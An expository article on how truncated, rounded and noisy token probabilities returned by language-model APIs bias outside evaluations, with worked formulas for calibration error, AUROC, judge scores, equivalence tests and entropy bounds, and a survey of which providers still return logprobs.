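# How Truncated, Rounded and Noisy Token Probabilities Bias Outside Evaluations of Language Models

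## What an API reports and what evaluators compute from it

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Before each token, the model assigns every entry in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Some companies that sell access to models report a few of these probabilities through an application programming interface (API), which customers' programs use to send requests to the model. Researchers, auditors and business users outside those companies use the probabilities to check whether a model is right as often as they imply, decide which of its answers to trust, and measure how highly it rates another model's work.

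An API usually returns probabilities for only the 5 to 20 most likely tokens at each position. It may round these values, and it often returns slightly different ones when the same request is sent twice. The size and direction of the effect on an evaluation's result depend on what the evaluator computes.

### From logits to logprobs

At each position in a text, the model's final layer outputs one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1,\dots,z_V$ into probabilities that add to one:

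$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{V}e^{z_j}}$$

A logprob is the natural logarithm of a token's probability. It is zero if the token is certain and negative otherwise. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives $\log p_i = z_i-\log\sum_j e^{z_j}$, so at any one position every logprob equals its logit minus the same constant.

Suppose a user asks a model whether the Danube is longer than the Rhine, and its vocabulary has only five tokens (real vocabularies have tens of thousands or more).

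| Token | Logit $z$ | $e^z$ | Probability | Logprob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 4 | 54.60 | 0.636 | −0.452 |
| It | 3 | 20.09 | 0.234 | −1.452 |
| That | 2 | 7.39 | 0.086 | −2.452 |
| No | 1 | 2.72 | 0.032 | −3.452 |
| Perhaps | 0 | 1.00 | 0.012 | −4.452 |

The exponentials add up to 85.79, whose logarithm, 4.452, is the constant that separates the logit column from the logprob column.

To produce an answer, the system normally draws a token at random. Many APIs let the user set a temperature $T$, which divides every logit before the softmax. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) defines logprobs as the logarithms of the probabilities at $T=1$. At $T=0.5$, the model in the table would output "Yes" with probability 0.865, but its logprob for "Yes" is still the logarithm of 0.636.

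A real response looks similar but has fewer rows. In OpenAI's developer tutorial *Using logprobs* (2023), GPT-4o mini sorts news headlines into four categories, and the API returns the two most likely tokens. For a headline about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra, it returned "Art" with a logprob of −0.0281 (97.23 percent) and "Sports" with −4.278 (1.39 percent). The remaining 1.4 percent or so, about as much as "Sports" received, belongs to tokens the response does not list. For a headline about a smartphone, the top token had a logprob of exactly 0.0, a probability of one, which would leave nothing for any other token. But the response also lists a second token at −18.75, about seven chances in a billion, so the 0.0 must have been rounded.

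The API also returns the logprob of each token the model generated. Evaluators add these up over an answer to get the logprob of the whole sequence, which they use to score and rank longer outputs.

### True scores and reported scores

Three lines of notation are enough to describe what happens between the model and the evaluator:

$$S=f(p)$$

$$y_t=\mathrm{top}_k\big(\mathrm{round}(\log p_t)\big)$$

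$$R_t=g(y_t)$$

The evaluator wants the full probability vector $p$ and would apply a measure $f$ to it to get the true score $S=f(p)$. On request $t$, the provider's machines compute a vector $p_t$ that may differ a little from $p$. The API rounds the logarithms of the entries in $p_t$, keeps the $k$ largest and returns them as the list $y_t$. (Some systems round the logits before the softmax instead, so $p_t$ already includes the rounding.) The evaluator applies a rule $g$ to this list to get the reported score $R_t=g(y_t)$. The bias of an evaluation is the average of $R_t-S$ over its items and requests.

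In the Danube example, let $S$ be the probability of "Yes" as a share of "Yes" and "No" together, which is $0.636/(0.636+0.032)$, or 0.953. An API with $k=3$ returns "Yes", "It" and "That". The missing mass (the total probability of the omitted tokens, including "No") is 0.043. An evaluator who counts an absent token as zero gets $R=1$. Rounding changes the returned values. On a very coarse grid of half-units, the logprob of "Yes" would go from −0.452 to −0.5, and its probability from 0.636 to 0.607. Noise changes the values between requests. If the logit for "Yes" came out as 4.1 on a second request, its probability would rise to 0.659. Such fluctuation is ordinary. When Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks in August 2025, the logprob of each token varied around its average. They attribute the variation to the other requests a server processes in the same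 batch and to differences between the machines that handle successive requests.

Part of the error comes from the evaluator's own rule $g$, so two evaluators who apply different rules to identical API output can publish different scores. One common rule is renormalization, which divides the returned probabilities of the relevant tokens by their sum. Chauvin and colleagues had tokens that appeared in some responses but not in others. When a token was absent, they gave it the lowest logprob in that response, which is the highest value it could have had.

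An evaluator must first specify which distribution $p$ is the target, and there are at least two candidates. The model in exact arithmetic is the distribution that the weights define if a computer performs every operation without rounding. The model as served is the distribution from which the provider's machines actually draw tokens, given their number formats, software and load. The two have different true scores. If a server rounds its logits and then samples from the result, the rounding is part of the model as served but an error relative to exact arithmetic. Noise makes the served distribution vary slightly between requests, so $S$ has to mean either the value on one request or the average over many. Exact arithmetic gives a single value, which may differ from even a long average of served responses.

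An auditor who wants to know how a product treats its users should take the served model as the target, at the temperature the product uses. Someone comparing two sets of published weights, whoever hosts them, has more reason to choose exact arithmetic as the target. Even for the served model, the logprobs may not describe the sampling exactly. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, one participant claimed that OpenAI computed its logprobs in a separate softmax, which hid special tokens and masked the values of sampled tokens ranked below the top 20. The participant offered no evidence, and outsiders would find the claim hard to check, but if it is right, $y_t$ describes a slightly different distribution from the one that produced the text.

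### Calibration, ranking and judge scores

A high probability does not guarantee a correct answer. In another of OpenAI's examples, GPT-4o had to decide whether an article about Ada Lovelace contained enough information to answer a question about her work with Charles Babbage. It answered "True" with 99.59 percent probability, although the tutorial listed the question as one the article only partly covers. Calibration measures how closely such probabilities match how often the model is right. In the simplest case, described in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025), a model that assigns 0.7 to each of ten answers and gets seven right is perfectly calibrated on those ten.

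Real scores seldom coincide like that, so evaluators sort them into bins, for example 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on. A reliability diagram plots the share of correct answers in each bin against the bin's average score, and a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. With $N$ items in $B$ bins, $n_b$ of them in bin $b$, where the average score is $\bar c_b$ and the share of correct answers $\bar y_b$,

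$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\bar y_b-\bar c_b\right|$$

Lane points out that a tiny change in one score can push an item across a bin boundary and make the metric jump. This matters when identical requests return different scores. Wide bins also let opposite errors cancel. With a single bin for all items, a model that is overconfident on half of them and equally underconfident on the other half gets an ECE of zero.

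Two other measures do without bins. Let $c_i$ be the score of item $i$ and $y_i$ its outcome, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect:

$$\text{Brier score}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

$$\text{log loss}=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i\log c_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-c_i)\big]$$

Lower is better for both the Brier score and log loss. Lane classes them as strictly proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probabilities. Unlike ECE, they also penalize a model for failing to tell right answers from wrong ones. For example, on a test where half the answers are correct, a model that assigns 0.5 to every answer has no calibration error, even though its probabilities don't help anyone identify the correct answers.

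A distorted score affects the Brier score and log loss very differently. If the model in the table had been wrong about the rivers, its true score of 0.953 would add 0.907 to the Brier sum and 3.05 to the log-loss sum. The reported score of 1 would raise the Brier contribution only to 1 but make the log loss infinite. An evaluator who reports log loss from truncated output therefore has to decide how to handle zero probabilities, and that choice can affect the average more than all the other items combined.

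Ranking asks less of the scores. A company that sends its least certain answers to a human reviewer needs only the order of the answers to be right. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct item has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counted as half. With $N_+$ correct items, indexed by $i$, and $N_-$ incorrect ones, indexed by $j$,

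$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac{1}{N_+N_-}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\Big(\mathbf 1[c_i>c_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf 1[c_i=c_j]\Big)$$

Random scores would get an AUROC of 0.5, and scores that rank every correct answer above every incorrect one would get 1. Halving every score would ruin a model's calibration but leave its AUROC unchanged, because AUROC depends only on their order. Distortions harm AUROC when they swap the order of items or tie them. For example, if a correct answer has a true score of 0.99 and an incorrect one has 0.95, and truncation turns both into 1, the pair counts as 0.5 instead of 1.

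Evaluators also use token probabilities when one language model grades the output of another. The grading model is known as an LLM judge. Asked for a mark from 1 to 5, it outputs a single digit, but its probabilities for all five digits carry more information, and an evaluator can average over them:

$$J=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}s\,p(s)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}p(s)}$$

If the judge's probabilities for the marks 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 are 0.30, 0.60, 0.07, 0.02 and 0.01, the average mark is 4.16. If the API returns only the top three, the average over those three is 4.24, because the two lowest marks are left out. The difference is small for one answer, but it becomes a problem when it is larger for some of the models being compared than for others.

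### Which providers still return logprobs

Logprobs have quickly become less available. In 2025 Chauvin and colleagues tested endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models from over 60 providers. They sent one short prompt to all 813 listed endpoints and got a valid response from 710. When they repeated the request and asked for logprobs, 164 endpoints returned them, or 23 percent of the 710. Fireworks AI and Azure returned 5 values per position, xAI returned 8 and every other provider returned 20. The 164 endpoints included all of xAI's available models, several OpenAI models, including the GPT-4.1 series, and open-weight models (ones whose weights anyone can download) from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral families. Because the percentage counts endpoints, an open-weight model hosted by ten companies can count ten times, and the figure doesn't measure how much of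 the world's usage runs on models with logprobs.

The most capable models mostly restrict or withhold logprobs. At OpenAI, access depends on reasoning, the hidden working-out that newer models do before they answer. According to participants in the forum thread on GPT-5, the company has never offered logprobs on its reasoning models, starting with o1-preview. GPT-5.1 is a partial exception because it lets users turn reasoning off. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a tester with reasoning off got the logprob of each written token from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.1 also returned up to five alternatives per position, the most the tester tried, but the other three models returned a server error for any request for two or more. A later post in the thread reports that GPT-5.4 had begun to accept requests for 20, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed. That post must date from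 after March 17, 2026, the release date OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) gives for GPT-5.4 mini.

In the undated thread *GPT-5.1/5.2*, another user reports a narrower gap, in which both models returned an empty list of logprobs when the request forced the answer into a fixed data format, while GPT-4.1 returned them as usual. Evaluators often force the format this way to get one clean label per item.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* (November 25, 2026 version) tells developers to remove all logprob settings from requests to GPT-6 family models unless reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't have that level, so they cannot return logprobs. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do have it, and the instruction implies that they can return logprobs with reasoning off, though OpenAI does not guarantee it.

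A score from a model with reasoning turned off describes that configuration, and most people who use the model for difficult work run a different one. Logprobs on a reasoning model's final answer would not solve this problem, because they would give the probability of the answer after one particular chain of reasoning. The model's overall probability of giving that answer is an average over every chain it could have produced. After a long argument for "Yes", the token "Yes" can have a probability near one even if the model would argue for "No" in a third of its attempts.

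Google offered logprobs and then withdrew them. Its earlier Gemini models either refused the request or, according to one user in *Get logprobs at output token level*, hit a daily limit after three calls. On July 16, 2025, *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced the feature for Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, with 1 to 20 alternatives per position. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, users of the Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro previews report that working code began to fail from one day to the next, with a message that the model did not support logprobs. On Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether this was a bug or a decision. The reply, online by August 26, 2026, was that the system was working as intended and that Gemini 3 models no longer return logprobs. J_Kvt could still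 get them from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The reply gave no reason. Secrecy is a plausible reason, since Chauvin and colleagues cite studies that used logprobs to reconstruct hidden prompts and to extract a proprietary model's hidden dimension and one of its layers.

xAI's *Chat Completions*, the reference page for its API as of October 24, 2026, still describes a setting for up to 8 alternatives but limits it to models older than Grok 4.20. On newer models, the API silently ignores the request. Anthropic lets developers use its Claude models through OpenAI's software, and the Chinese edition of its undated guide, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, lists the logprobs field of the response as always empty. According to the English edition, *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, most unsupported fields in a request produce no error. Without an error, an automated evaluation that treats a missing value as zero probability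 will keep producing scores after the data stop arriving.

Open-weight models are the main exception to the trend, at least where the host returns logprobs. DeepSeek's own service may still do so when its V4 model reasons. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, which dates from before August 2026, lists four settings that have no effect in that mode, and logprobs are not among them, though this is weak evidence that they work. An evaluator with suitable hardware can instead run the downloaded weights and get the complete vector of logits at every position. This copy may differ from what a commercial host serves, because hosts use different software and number formats and sometimes change a model without notice. But the evaluator can use it to compute $S$ from the full output, then cut, round or perturb that output as an API would, compute $R$ from the result, and measure the difference directly.

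## Truncation when the answer is one of a few tokens

In a multiple-choice test, the model is supposed to answer with a single letter, and the evaluator reads the token probabilities at the answer's position. Only a few tokens matter, and they usually rank among the most probable. Truncation therefore tends to cause little error, and the evaluator can calculate the largest possible error from the API's response.

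### How far off the confidence can be

Let $q$ be the probability of the model's preferred answer, $a$ the total probability of the answer tokens that the API returned, and $m$ the total probability of the answer tokens that it left out. The true confidence is the preferred answer's share of all the answer tokens. Renormalization gives its share of the returned ones:

$$S=\frac{q}{a+m}\qquad\qquad R=\frac{q}{a}$$

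The reported confidence is never below the true one, and the excess, as a fraction of the reported confidence, is

$$\frac{R-S}{R}=\frac{m}{a+m}$$

If the missing answers hold 1 percent of the probability of all the answers, a reported confidence of 0.80 should be 0.792.

The evaluator does not know $m$ but can limit it in two ways. The missing answers cannot hold more than the missing mass $M$. And because the API returns the $k$ likeliest tokens, no omitted token can be more likely than the last one on the list, whose probability is $p_{(k)}$. With $u$ answer tokens missing,

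$$m\le\min\big(M,\;u\,p_{(k)}\big)$$

Suppose an API with $k=20$ returns A with probability 0.6 and B with 0.3, but not C or D. The 20 returned tokens add up to 0.995, so the missing mass is 0.005. The 20th token has probability 0.0005, and neither C nor D can exceed that, so together they hold at most 0.001. The reported confidence in A is 0.6/0.9, or 0.6667, and the true one is at least 0.6/0.901, or 0.6659. Using the missing mass alone, the evaluator would get a lower bound of only 0.6630. The difference matters because the missing mass can be much larger than in this example. *HALT* (2026), which uses logprobs to detect false statements in generated text, reports that the top 20 tokens held between 95 and 99.7 percent of the probability across 12 models.

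If at least one answer token is returned, truncation cannot change which answer the evaluator picks, and so cannot change accuracy, because no missing token is more likely than a returned one. Truncation changes an item's Brier score by at most twice the excess $R-S$, so by less than 0.002 in the example. It changes ECE by at most the average excess over all items, unless a score crosses a bin boundary.

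Log loss has no such limit, since it becomes infinite when the correct answer's reported probability is zero. If C was correct in the example, its true share of the answer tokens is at most 0.0005/0.9005, or about 0.00056, so the true loss is at least 7.5, with no upper limit.

### When the bound becomes loose

A shorter list weakens the guarantee. Suppose the same model is available through an API with $k=5$, which returns A, B and three other tokens with probabilities 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. C and D could now hold up to 0.02 between them, so the true confidence could be anywhere from 0.652 to 0.667. The bias is the same as it was with 20 tokens, but the evaluator can no longer show that it is tiny. The probability omitted from a short list varies a great deal by model and task. The documentation for *logprobe 0.1.0*, a program that checks logprob data for errors, reports a missing mass of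 0.10 percent for GPT-4o mini on a factual prompt with $k=5$, and 30 percent for the much older GPT-2 on a short text.

With $k=1$, renormalization is useless, because dividing the answer token's probability by itself always gives a confidence of 1. Evaluators face this case with some of OpenAI's GPT-5 models, which return only the logprob of the token they generated. They can still use the raw probability $q$ as a lower limit on $S$, because the answer tokens' probabilities add up to at most 1. If the model generated "A" with probability 0.6, its true confidence among the four letters is between 0.6 and 1.

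More answer options also widen the interval. If the question in the first example had ten options and eight were missing, those eight could have a total probability of up to 0.004, and the true confidence could be as low as 0.6637.

Many labels also correspond to more than one token. Most tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, treat "A" at the start of a line and "A" after a space as different tokens. In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) add the probabilities of the two forms before comparing answers. An evaluator who skips this step can make a far larger error than any in the examples so far. For example, if the plain "A" has probability 0.35, "A" with a space 0.25 and the plain "B" 0.30, counting only the plain letters gives a confidence in A of 0.54 instead of 0.67.

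When the evaluator counts both forms, truncation can bias the result in either direction, because some of the missing probability may belong to the preferred answer. If the API in the first example returned only the plain forms of A and B, six answer tokens would be missing, including the spaced form of A. The true confidence would then lie between 0.6648 and 0.6669, so the reported 0.6667 could be too high or slightly too low.

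The uncertainty is largest when the model tends to open with something other than a letter, such as "The" or "Let". The letters then share a small part of the probability, and even a tiny $m$ can be a large fraction of it. Suppose A has probability 0.0012 and B has 0.0006, C and D are missing, and the 20th probability is 0.0005. The reported confidence is again 0.6667, but the true one could be as low as 0.43. If none of the letters is on the list, evaluators cannot compute a confidence by renormalizing.

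Scoring can also fail when a model begins with words other than its answer, and a complete probability vector would not fix this. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested small open-weight models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and scored each answer by its first character. With four ordinary prompts, the average accuracy of their five main models was 0.796. When the prompt asked the models to think step by step, average accuracy fell to 0.142, well below the 0.25 expected from guessing, because the models usually began with a word of reasoning, which the scorer marked as a wrong answer. Karmakar and Chatterjee then added "Final answer:" to the same reasoning, allowed only the four letters as output, and got an accuracy of 0.808.

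Even when the prompt doesn't ask for reasoning, the first token can be a poor guide to the model's written answer. *My Answer is C* compares the option with the highest first-token probability to the option in the written answer, for models trained to follow instructions. In the worst comparisons, the two disagreed more than 60 percent of the time, partly because some models began with "Sure" or refused to answer.

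An evaluator can avoid truncation bias altogether by using $q$, which the API reports directly, without renormalizing it. But $q$ is the probability that the model starts with that letter, while the renormalized value is the probability of that letter given that the model starts with one of the options. Karmakar and Chatterjee computed ECE both ways in 125 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, and the two versions differed by 0.149 on average. In the most extreme case, Mistral-7B-Instruct classified the sentiment of film reviews and had an ECE of 0.891 with raw probabilities and 0.066 with renormalized ones. Such a gap can appear when a model gives nearly all of the label probability to the right label but will probably write something else first. Published ECE figures often don't state which version they use, and the choice can affect the result far more than the length of the list.

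### How often answer tokens are missing

Karmakar and Chatterjee requested the 200 likeliest tokens at the answer position, ten times as many as the most generous commercial APIs return. They counted how often all the valid labels were among them:

| Dataset | Task | Labels | Items with every label in the top 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Sentiment of film reviews | 2 | 98.0% |
| MNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 3 | 99.3% |
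| AG News | Topic of a news story | 4 | 89.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | School science | 4 | 84.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions in many subjects | 10 | 78.6% |

In more than a fifth of the MMLU-Pro items, at least one letter ranked below 200th. With $k=20$ the share can only be higher. An evaluator who discarded every item with an incomplete set of labels would lose a lot of data, and probably not at random, since an option is most likely to drop off the list when the model gives it a very low probability.

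Evaluators rarely need to discard items with missing labels, because those labels hold so little probability. A token that ranks below 200th cannot have a probability above 1/200, and normally has far less. Karmakar and Chatterjee report that the returned labels covered more than 96 percent of the label probability on every dataset, and they conclude that truncation had only a second-order effect on their ECE figures. Since they could not see the probabilities of tokens outside the top 200, the 96 percent must be an estimate or a lower limit. If the returned labels held exactly 96 percent of an item's label probability, a reported confidence of 0.80 would correspond to a true confidence of 0.768. That difference of 0.032 is much smaller than the 0.149 gap between the two definitions of ECE, but large enough to matter in a close comparison between two models.

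The models tested had between 1 and 8 billion parameters, and some prompts led them to begin their answers with ordinary words instead of labels. With larger models and clear instructions, more of the labels probably appear among the top tokens returned.

Questions with two possible answers are even easier to score from a truncated list. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) asks models for a YES or NO verdict on solutions to mathematics problems and uses the probability of YES as a score. It compares scores from the full distribution with scores from the top 20 and top 40 tokens, using three open-weight models and two problem sets. Truncation changed AUROC by at most 0.000092. The evaluator assigned a neutral score of 0.5 when neither word was on the list. This happened in at most 7 of 4,883 records for any combination of model and problem set, and never in four of the six combinations.

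### Testing for equality

A very small difference between two ECE values does not by itself prove that truncation is harmless, because another set of questions might give a larger difference. *When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck*, whose abstract is on the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) website, addresses this with a formal test of equivalence.

The abstract lists no authors, but the work is very probably Robert Sneiderman's. Sneiderman (2026), in *What Your LLM API Isn't Telling You About Token Probabilities*, reports the same four self-hosted models, 167 questions, margin of 0.02 ECE, and range of 0.15 to 0.29 for another effect. This is strong evidence but not proof, because Sneiderman, who also wrote logprobe, mentioned a paper in preparation under a different title.

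The paper's argument about method begins with a common mistake, which is to treat a non-significant difference as evidence of no difference. In an ordinary significance test, the researcher assumes that two conditions give the same result and looks for evidence against that assumption. Failure to find such evidence may just mean that the sample was too small, so a researcher can make a finding of "no significant difference" more likely by testing fewer questions. Suppose a comparison of truncated and complete output on 50 questions gives a difference in ECE of 0.01, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.08. The difference is not statistically significant because the interval includes zero, but the data are also compatible with a change of 0.08, which would exceed the entire calibration error of a good model.

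Two one-sided tests, or TOST, reverse the burden of proof. The researcher first chooses a margin $\delta$, the smallest difference that would matter in practice, and then tries to reject two hypotheses about the true difference $\Delta$:

$$H_1:\ \Delta\le-\delta\qquad\qquad H_2:\ \Delta\ge\delta$$

The researcher may call the conditions equivalent only after rejecting both hypotheses. At the usual 5 percent level, this means checking that the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. A small sample gives a wide interval and fails the test, so a careless study no longer helps the researcher claim equivalence. The researcher has to fix the margin $\delta$ before seeing the results, because some margin will always be wide enough to contain them.

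The audit computes the confidence interval with a paired bootstrap. A computer draws questions at random from the original set, with replacement, until it has a new set of the same size. Each question keeps its scores from both conditions. The computer calculates the ECE under each condition and the difference between the two, then repeats the process many times. The spread of the differences gives the interval. Pairing removes most of the noise, since a set with many hard questions is hard under both conditions.

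Sneiderman ran the models on rented or owned hardware with vLLM, a program for serving open-weight models, which could return about 99,000 logprobs per position, close to the whole vocabulary. Sneiderman then cut the same output to 13 lengths, from a single token to the full list, and recalculated the calibration error (ECE) at each. The error was flat from $k=5$ upward. According to the abstract, truncation changed ECE by at most 0.00006 in the four self-hosted conditions, all of which passed the equivalence test at a margin of 0.02.

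The change is more than 300 times smaller than the margin. On a set of 167 questions, it is about the effect of moving the confidence on one question by 0.01. It is also tiny compared with the models' own calibration errors. Sneiderman found ECE values for 11 models, ranging from 0.066 for Qwen3-235B to 0.564 for Gemma-3n-E4B. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* also finds that 15 chat models are consistently miscalibrated on multiple-choice questions.

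The abstract also gives a theoretical reason for the result, namely that the missing answer-token mass limits the effect on renormalized confidence. This holds in general only if one measures the missing mass as a share of the total answer-token mass, $m/(a+m)$. The raw $m$ is a good approximation when the letters hold nearly all the probability, as they do when a model follows the instruction to answer with one letter. In the earlier example where A had a probability of 0.0012, the possible error of 0.24 was more than 200 times the largest possible $m$. The audit's finding therefore applies to forced four-choice questions with models that follow this instruction, and evaluators should check the bound before they extend it to ten options or to models that begin their answers with other words. The finding does not apply to open-ended text, where Sneiderman found roughly 100 times as much missing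 mass.

A second part of the audit shows how hard it can be to establish equivalence. It compares three pairs of measurement conditions on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, using an equivalence margin of 0.015 in the Brier score. All three comparisons were inconclusive. For one pair, which differed in temperature, the confidence interval excluded zero, so the direction of the effect was clear, but it was still uncertain whether the effect was larger than the margin.

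The test is hard to pass with so few questions. The half-width of a 90 percent confidence interval for an average is about $1.645\,\sigma/\sqrt n$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the differences between paired scores. With $n=198$, the half-width is below 0.015 only if $\sigma$ is below 0.13. If two conditions often give quite different confidence on the same question, the test fails even when the differences average zero. Halving the interval would take four times as many questions, but GPQA Diamond has only these 198.

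For truncation, the evaluator can often avoid the problem by using the bound instead of a statistical test. If the largest possible excess averages 0.001 over the questions, truncation cannot have changed the Brier score on those questions by more than 0.002, however few there are. Differences without such a bound, such as those caused by temperature or prompt wording, still require a statistical test.

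### Answers of several tokens

When the answer is a name, a number or a phrase, it usually takes several tokens, and the evaluator has to combine their probabilities into one confidence score. Sneiderman compared five common formulas. Suppose a model writes a three-token answer and gives the tokens probabilities of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.95:

| Formula | Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | Product of the three | 0.51 |
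| Lowest token | Smallest of the three | 0.60 |
| Geometric mean | Cube root of the product | 0.80 |
| Arithmetic mean | Sum divided by three | 0.82 |
| First token only | First of the three | 0.90 |

Depending on the model, the choice of formula changed ECE by 0.15 to 0.29, at least 2,500 times the largest effect of truncation in the multiple-choice audit. *When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck* reports the same range and finds that, of the steps it examined other than truncation, the formula affected calibration most.

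The formulas give different values because they measure different things. The sequence probability is the chance that the model writes exactly this string, and it falls as the number of tokens grows. If one model's tokenizer splits a name into two tokens and another's splits it into four, and every token has a probability of 0.9, the first model gets a confidence of 0.81 and the second 0.66. The geometric mean is 0.9 for both, but it is not the probability of any particular event, so there is no strong reason to expect it to match the share of correct answers. The first token's probability can leave out the uncertainty that matters most. A model may give "New" a probability near 1 and then split the next token's probability about evenly between "York" and "Delhi".

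When "New York" and "New York City" are both correct, the model divides its probability between them, so even the sequence probability of one string understates how likely the model is to give the answer. An evaluator who wants the probability of the answer has to add up the probabilities of all the strings that express it.

These differences would remain if the API returned logprobs for the entire vocabulary, because all five formulas use only the logprobs of the tokens the model wrote, which truncation normally leaves intact. Two evaluators with the same complete data can therefore publish ECE values 0.2 apart, so a calibration figure for multi-token answers means little unless the evaluator states the formula and chose it before seeing the results.

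## Truncation when the measure needs the rest of the distribution

Many measures, unlike confidence in a multiple-choice answer, require the probabilities of tokens that the API leaves out. Entropy and the divergence between two models are sums over the whole vocabulary. The perplexity of a text and the probability of a rare word depend on particular tokens, which may rank far below 20th.

### Entropy

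Entropy describes how uncertain a model is about the next token. Researchers use it to flag answers that may be false, because wrong answers tend to come with higher entropy. It is the average of $-\ln p$ over the vocabulary, weighted by probability:

$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{V}p_i\ln p_i$$

Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Because $-\ln p$ is large for unlikely tokens, the tail (all the tokens the API did not return) makes up a larger share of the entropy than of the probability.

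The evaluator cannot calculate this contribution, $T$, but can put limits on it. No omitted token is more likely than the last one on the list, so $-\ln p$ is at least $-\ln p_{(k)}$ for every token in the tail. At the other extreme, a missing mass of $M$ contributes most when the $V-k$ omitted tokens share it equally. Therefore

$$-M\ln p_{(k)}\;\le\;T\;\le\;M\ln\frac{V-k}{M}$$

If $M$ is smaller than $p_{(k)}$, it can replace $p_{(k)}$ in the lower limit.

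Suppose the 20 tokens returned at a position leave out 0.0115 of the probability, the 20th has probability 0.001, and the vocabulary has 200,000 tokens. The missing tokens then contribute between 0.079 and 0.192 nats to the entropy. If the returned tokens contribute 0.932 nats, the true entropy is between 1.012 and 1.124 nats, and the missing 1.15 percent of the probability accounts for 8 to 17 percent of that entropy.

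Most evaluators report a single number instead of this interval. Moslonka, Garnier and colleagues (2025), in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, drop the tail and add up the terms for the returned tokens, a sum written here as $H_k$. *HALT* renormalizes the returned probabilities first. *Entropy Heat-Mapping* (2025), which uses GPT-4o's entropy to locate mistakes in its transcriptions of scanned text, treats the whole tail as one "other" token. In the example, these treatments give:

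| Treatment | Formula | Estimate (nats) | Too low by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the tail | $H_k$ | 0.932 | 0.079 to 0.192 |
| Renormalize | $H_k/(1-M)+\ln(1-M)$ | 0.932 | 0.080 to 0.192 |
| One "other" token | $H_k-M\ln M$ | 0.984 | 0.028 to 0.140 |

All three entropy estimates are biased downward. Dropping the tail leaves out its positive contribution to entropy. Renormalizing moves probability from the least likely tokens to the most likely, which always lowers entropy. *AdaKP* (2026), a paper on choosing training material for reasoning models, warns that the renormalized estimate can be too high if a single omitted token holds a lot of probability, but an API that returns the most likely tokens would have included that token. Grouping the tail into one "other" token accounts for its total probability but ignores the uncertainty about which tail token would come next.

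Renormalizing does not reliably improve on dropping the tail, because it gives a higher figure only when $H_k$ is above about 1 nat and a slightly lower one otherwise. An evaluator who needs one conservative number should use the lower end of the interval (1.012 in the example), which never exceeds the true entropy and is always at least as close to it as any of the three estimates.

The upper limit can be lower if the system itself cuts off the distribution. Moslonka and colleagues let their models sample only from the 50 most likely tokens, so they spread the missing mass over the rest of those 50. Doing the same in the example would reduce the upper limit from 0.192 to 0.090. Users of a commercial API seldom know whether such a cutoff exists. Even if it does, the reported logprobs may come from the distribution before the cutoff, in which case the higher limit applies.

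Another approach is to guess the shape of the tail. *Glimpse* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) does this to detect machine-written text, using a mathematical curve or a small neural network to extend the list until the probabilities add up to one. In the simplest version, each omitted token's probability is a fixed fraction of the previous token's. In the example, that fraction would be 0.92 and the tail would contribute 0.091 nats, near the bottom of the interval. A curve that falls more slowly would give a higher figure, and the API's response does not show which curve is right.

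A better formula cannot recover the tail exactly from 20 values either. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes*, studied seven open-weight models whose final-layer weights they knew. Even with those weights, the number of returned logprobs must exceed the model's hidden dimension to determine the full distribution. The hidden dimension is the length of the vector from which the final layer computes the logits. The smallest of the seven models requires 2,049 logprobs.

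### Missing mass in open-ended text

The size of these errors depends on how much probability the list leaves out, and measurements differ widely. Sneiderman generated 140 open-ended completions with 1,000 logprobs per position and found that the top 20 left out more than 1 percent of the probability at about one position in five. The documentation for *logprobe* reports an average missing mass of 1.15 percent over 150 positions of creative writing by GPT-4o mini, also with 20 tokens. For code written by the same model at temperature zero, the missing mass was close to zero even with five tokens.

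*logprobe* also reports an "entropy bias" of 0.0155 bits, or 0.011 nats, for the creative sample. This is the difference between the renormalized entropy and the entropy with the tail dropped. Both estimates are too low, so their difference does not measure how far either is from the true entropy. In the single-position example above, which has the same missing mass, that error was at least seven times larger than the reported bias.

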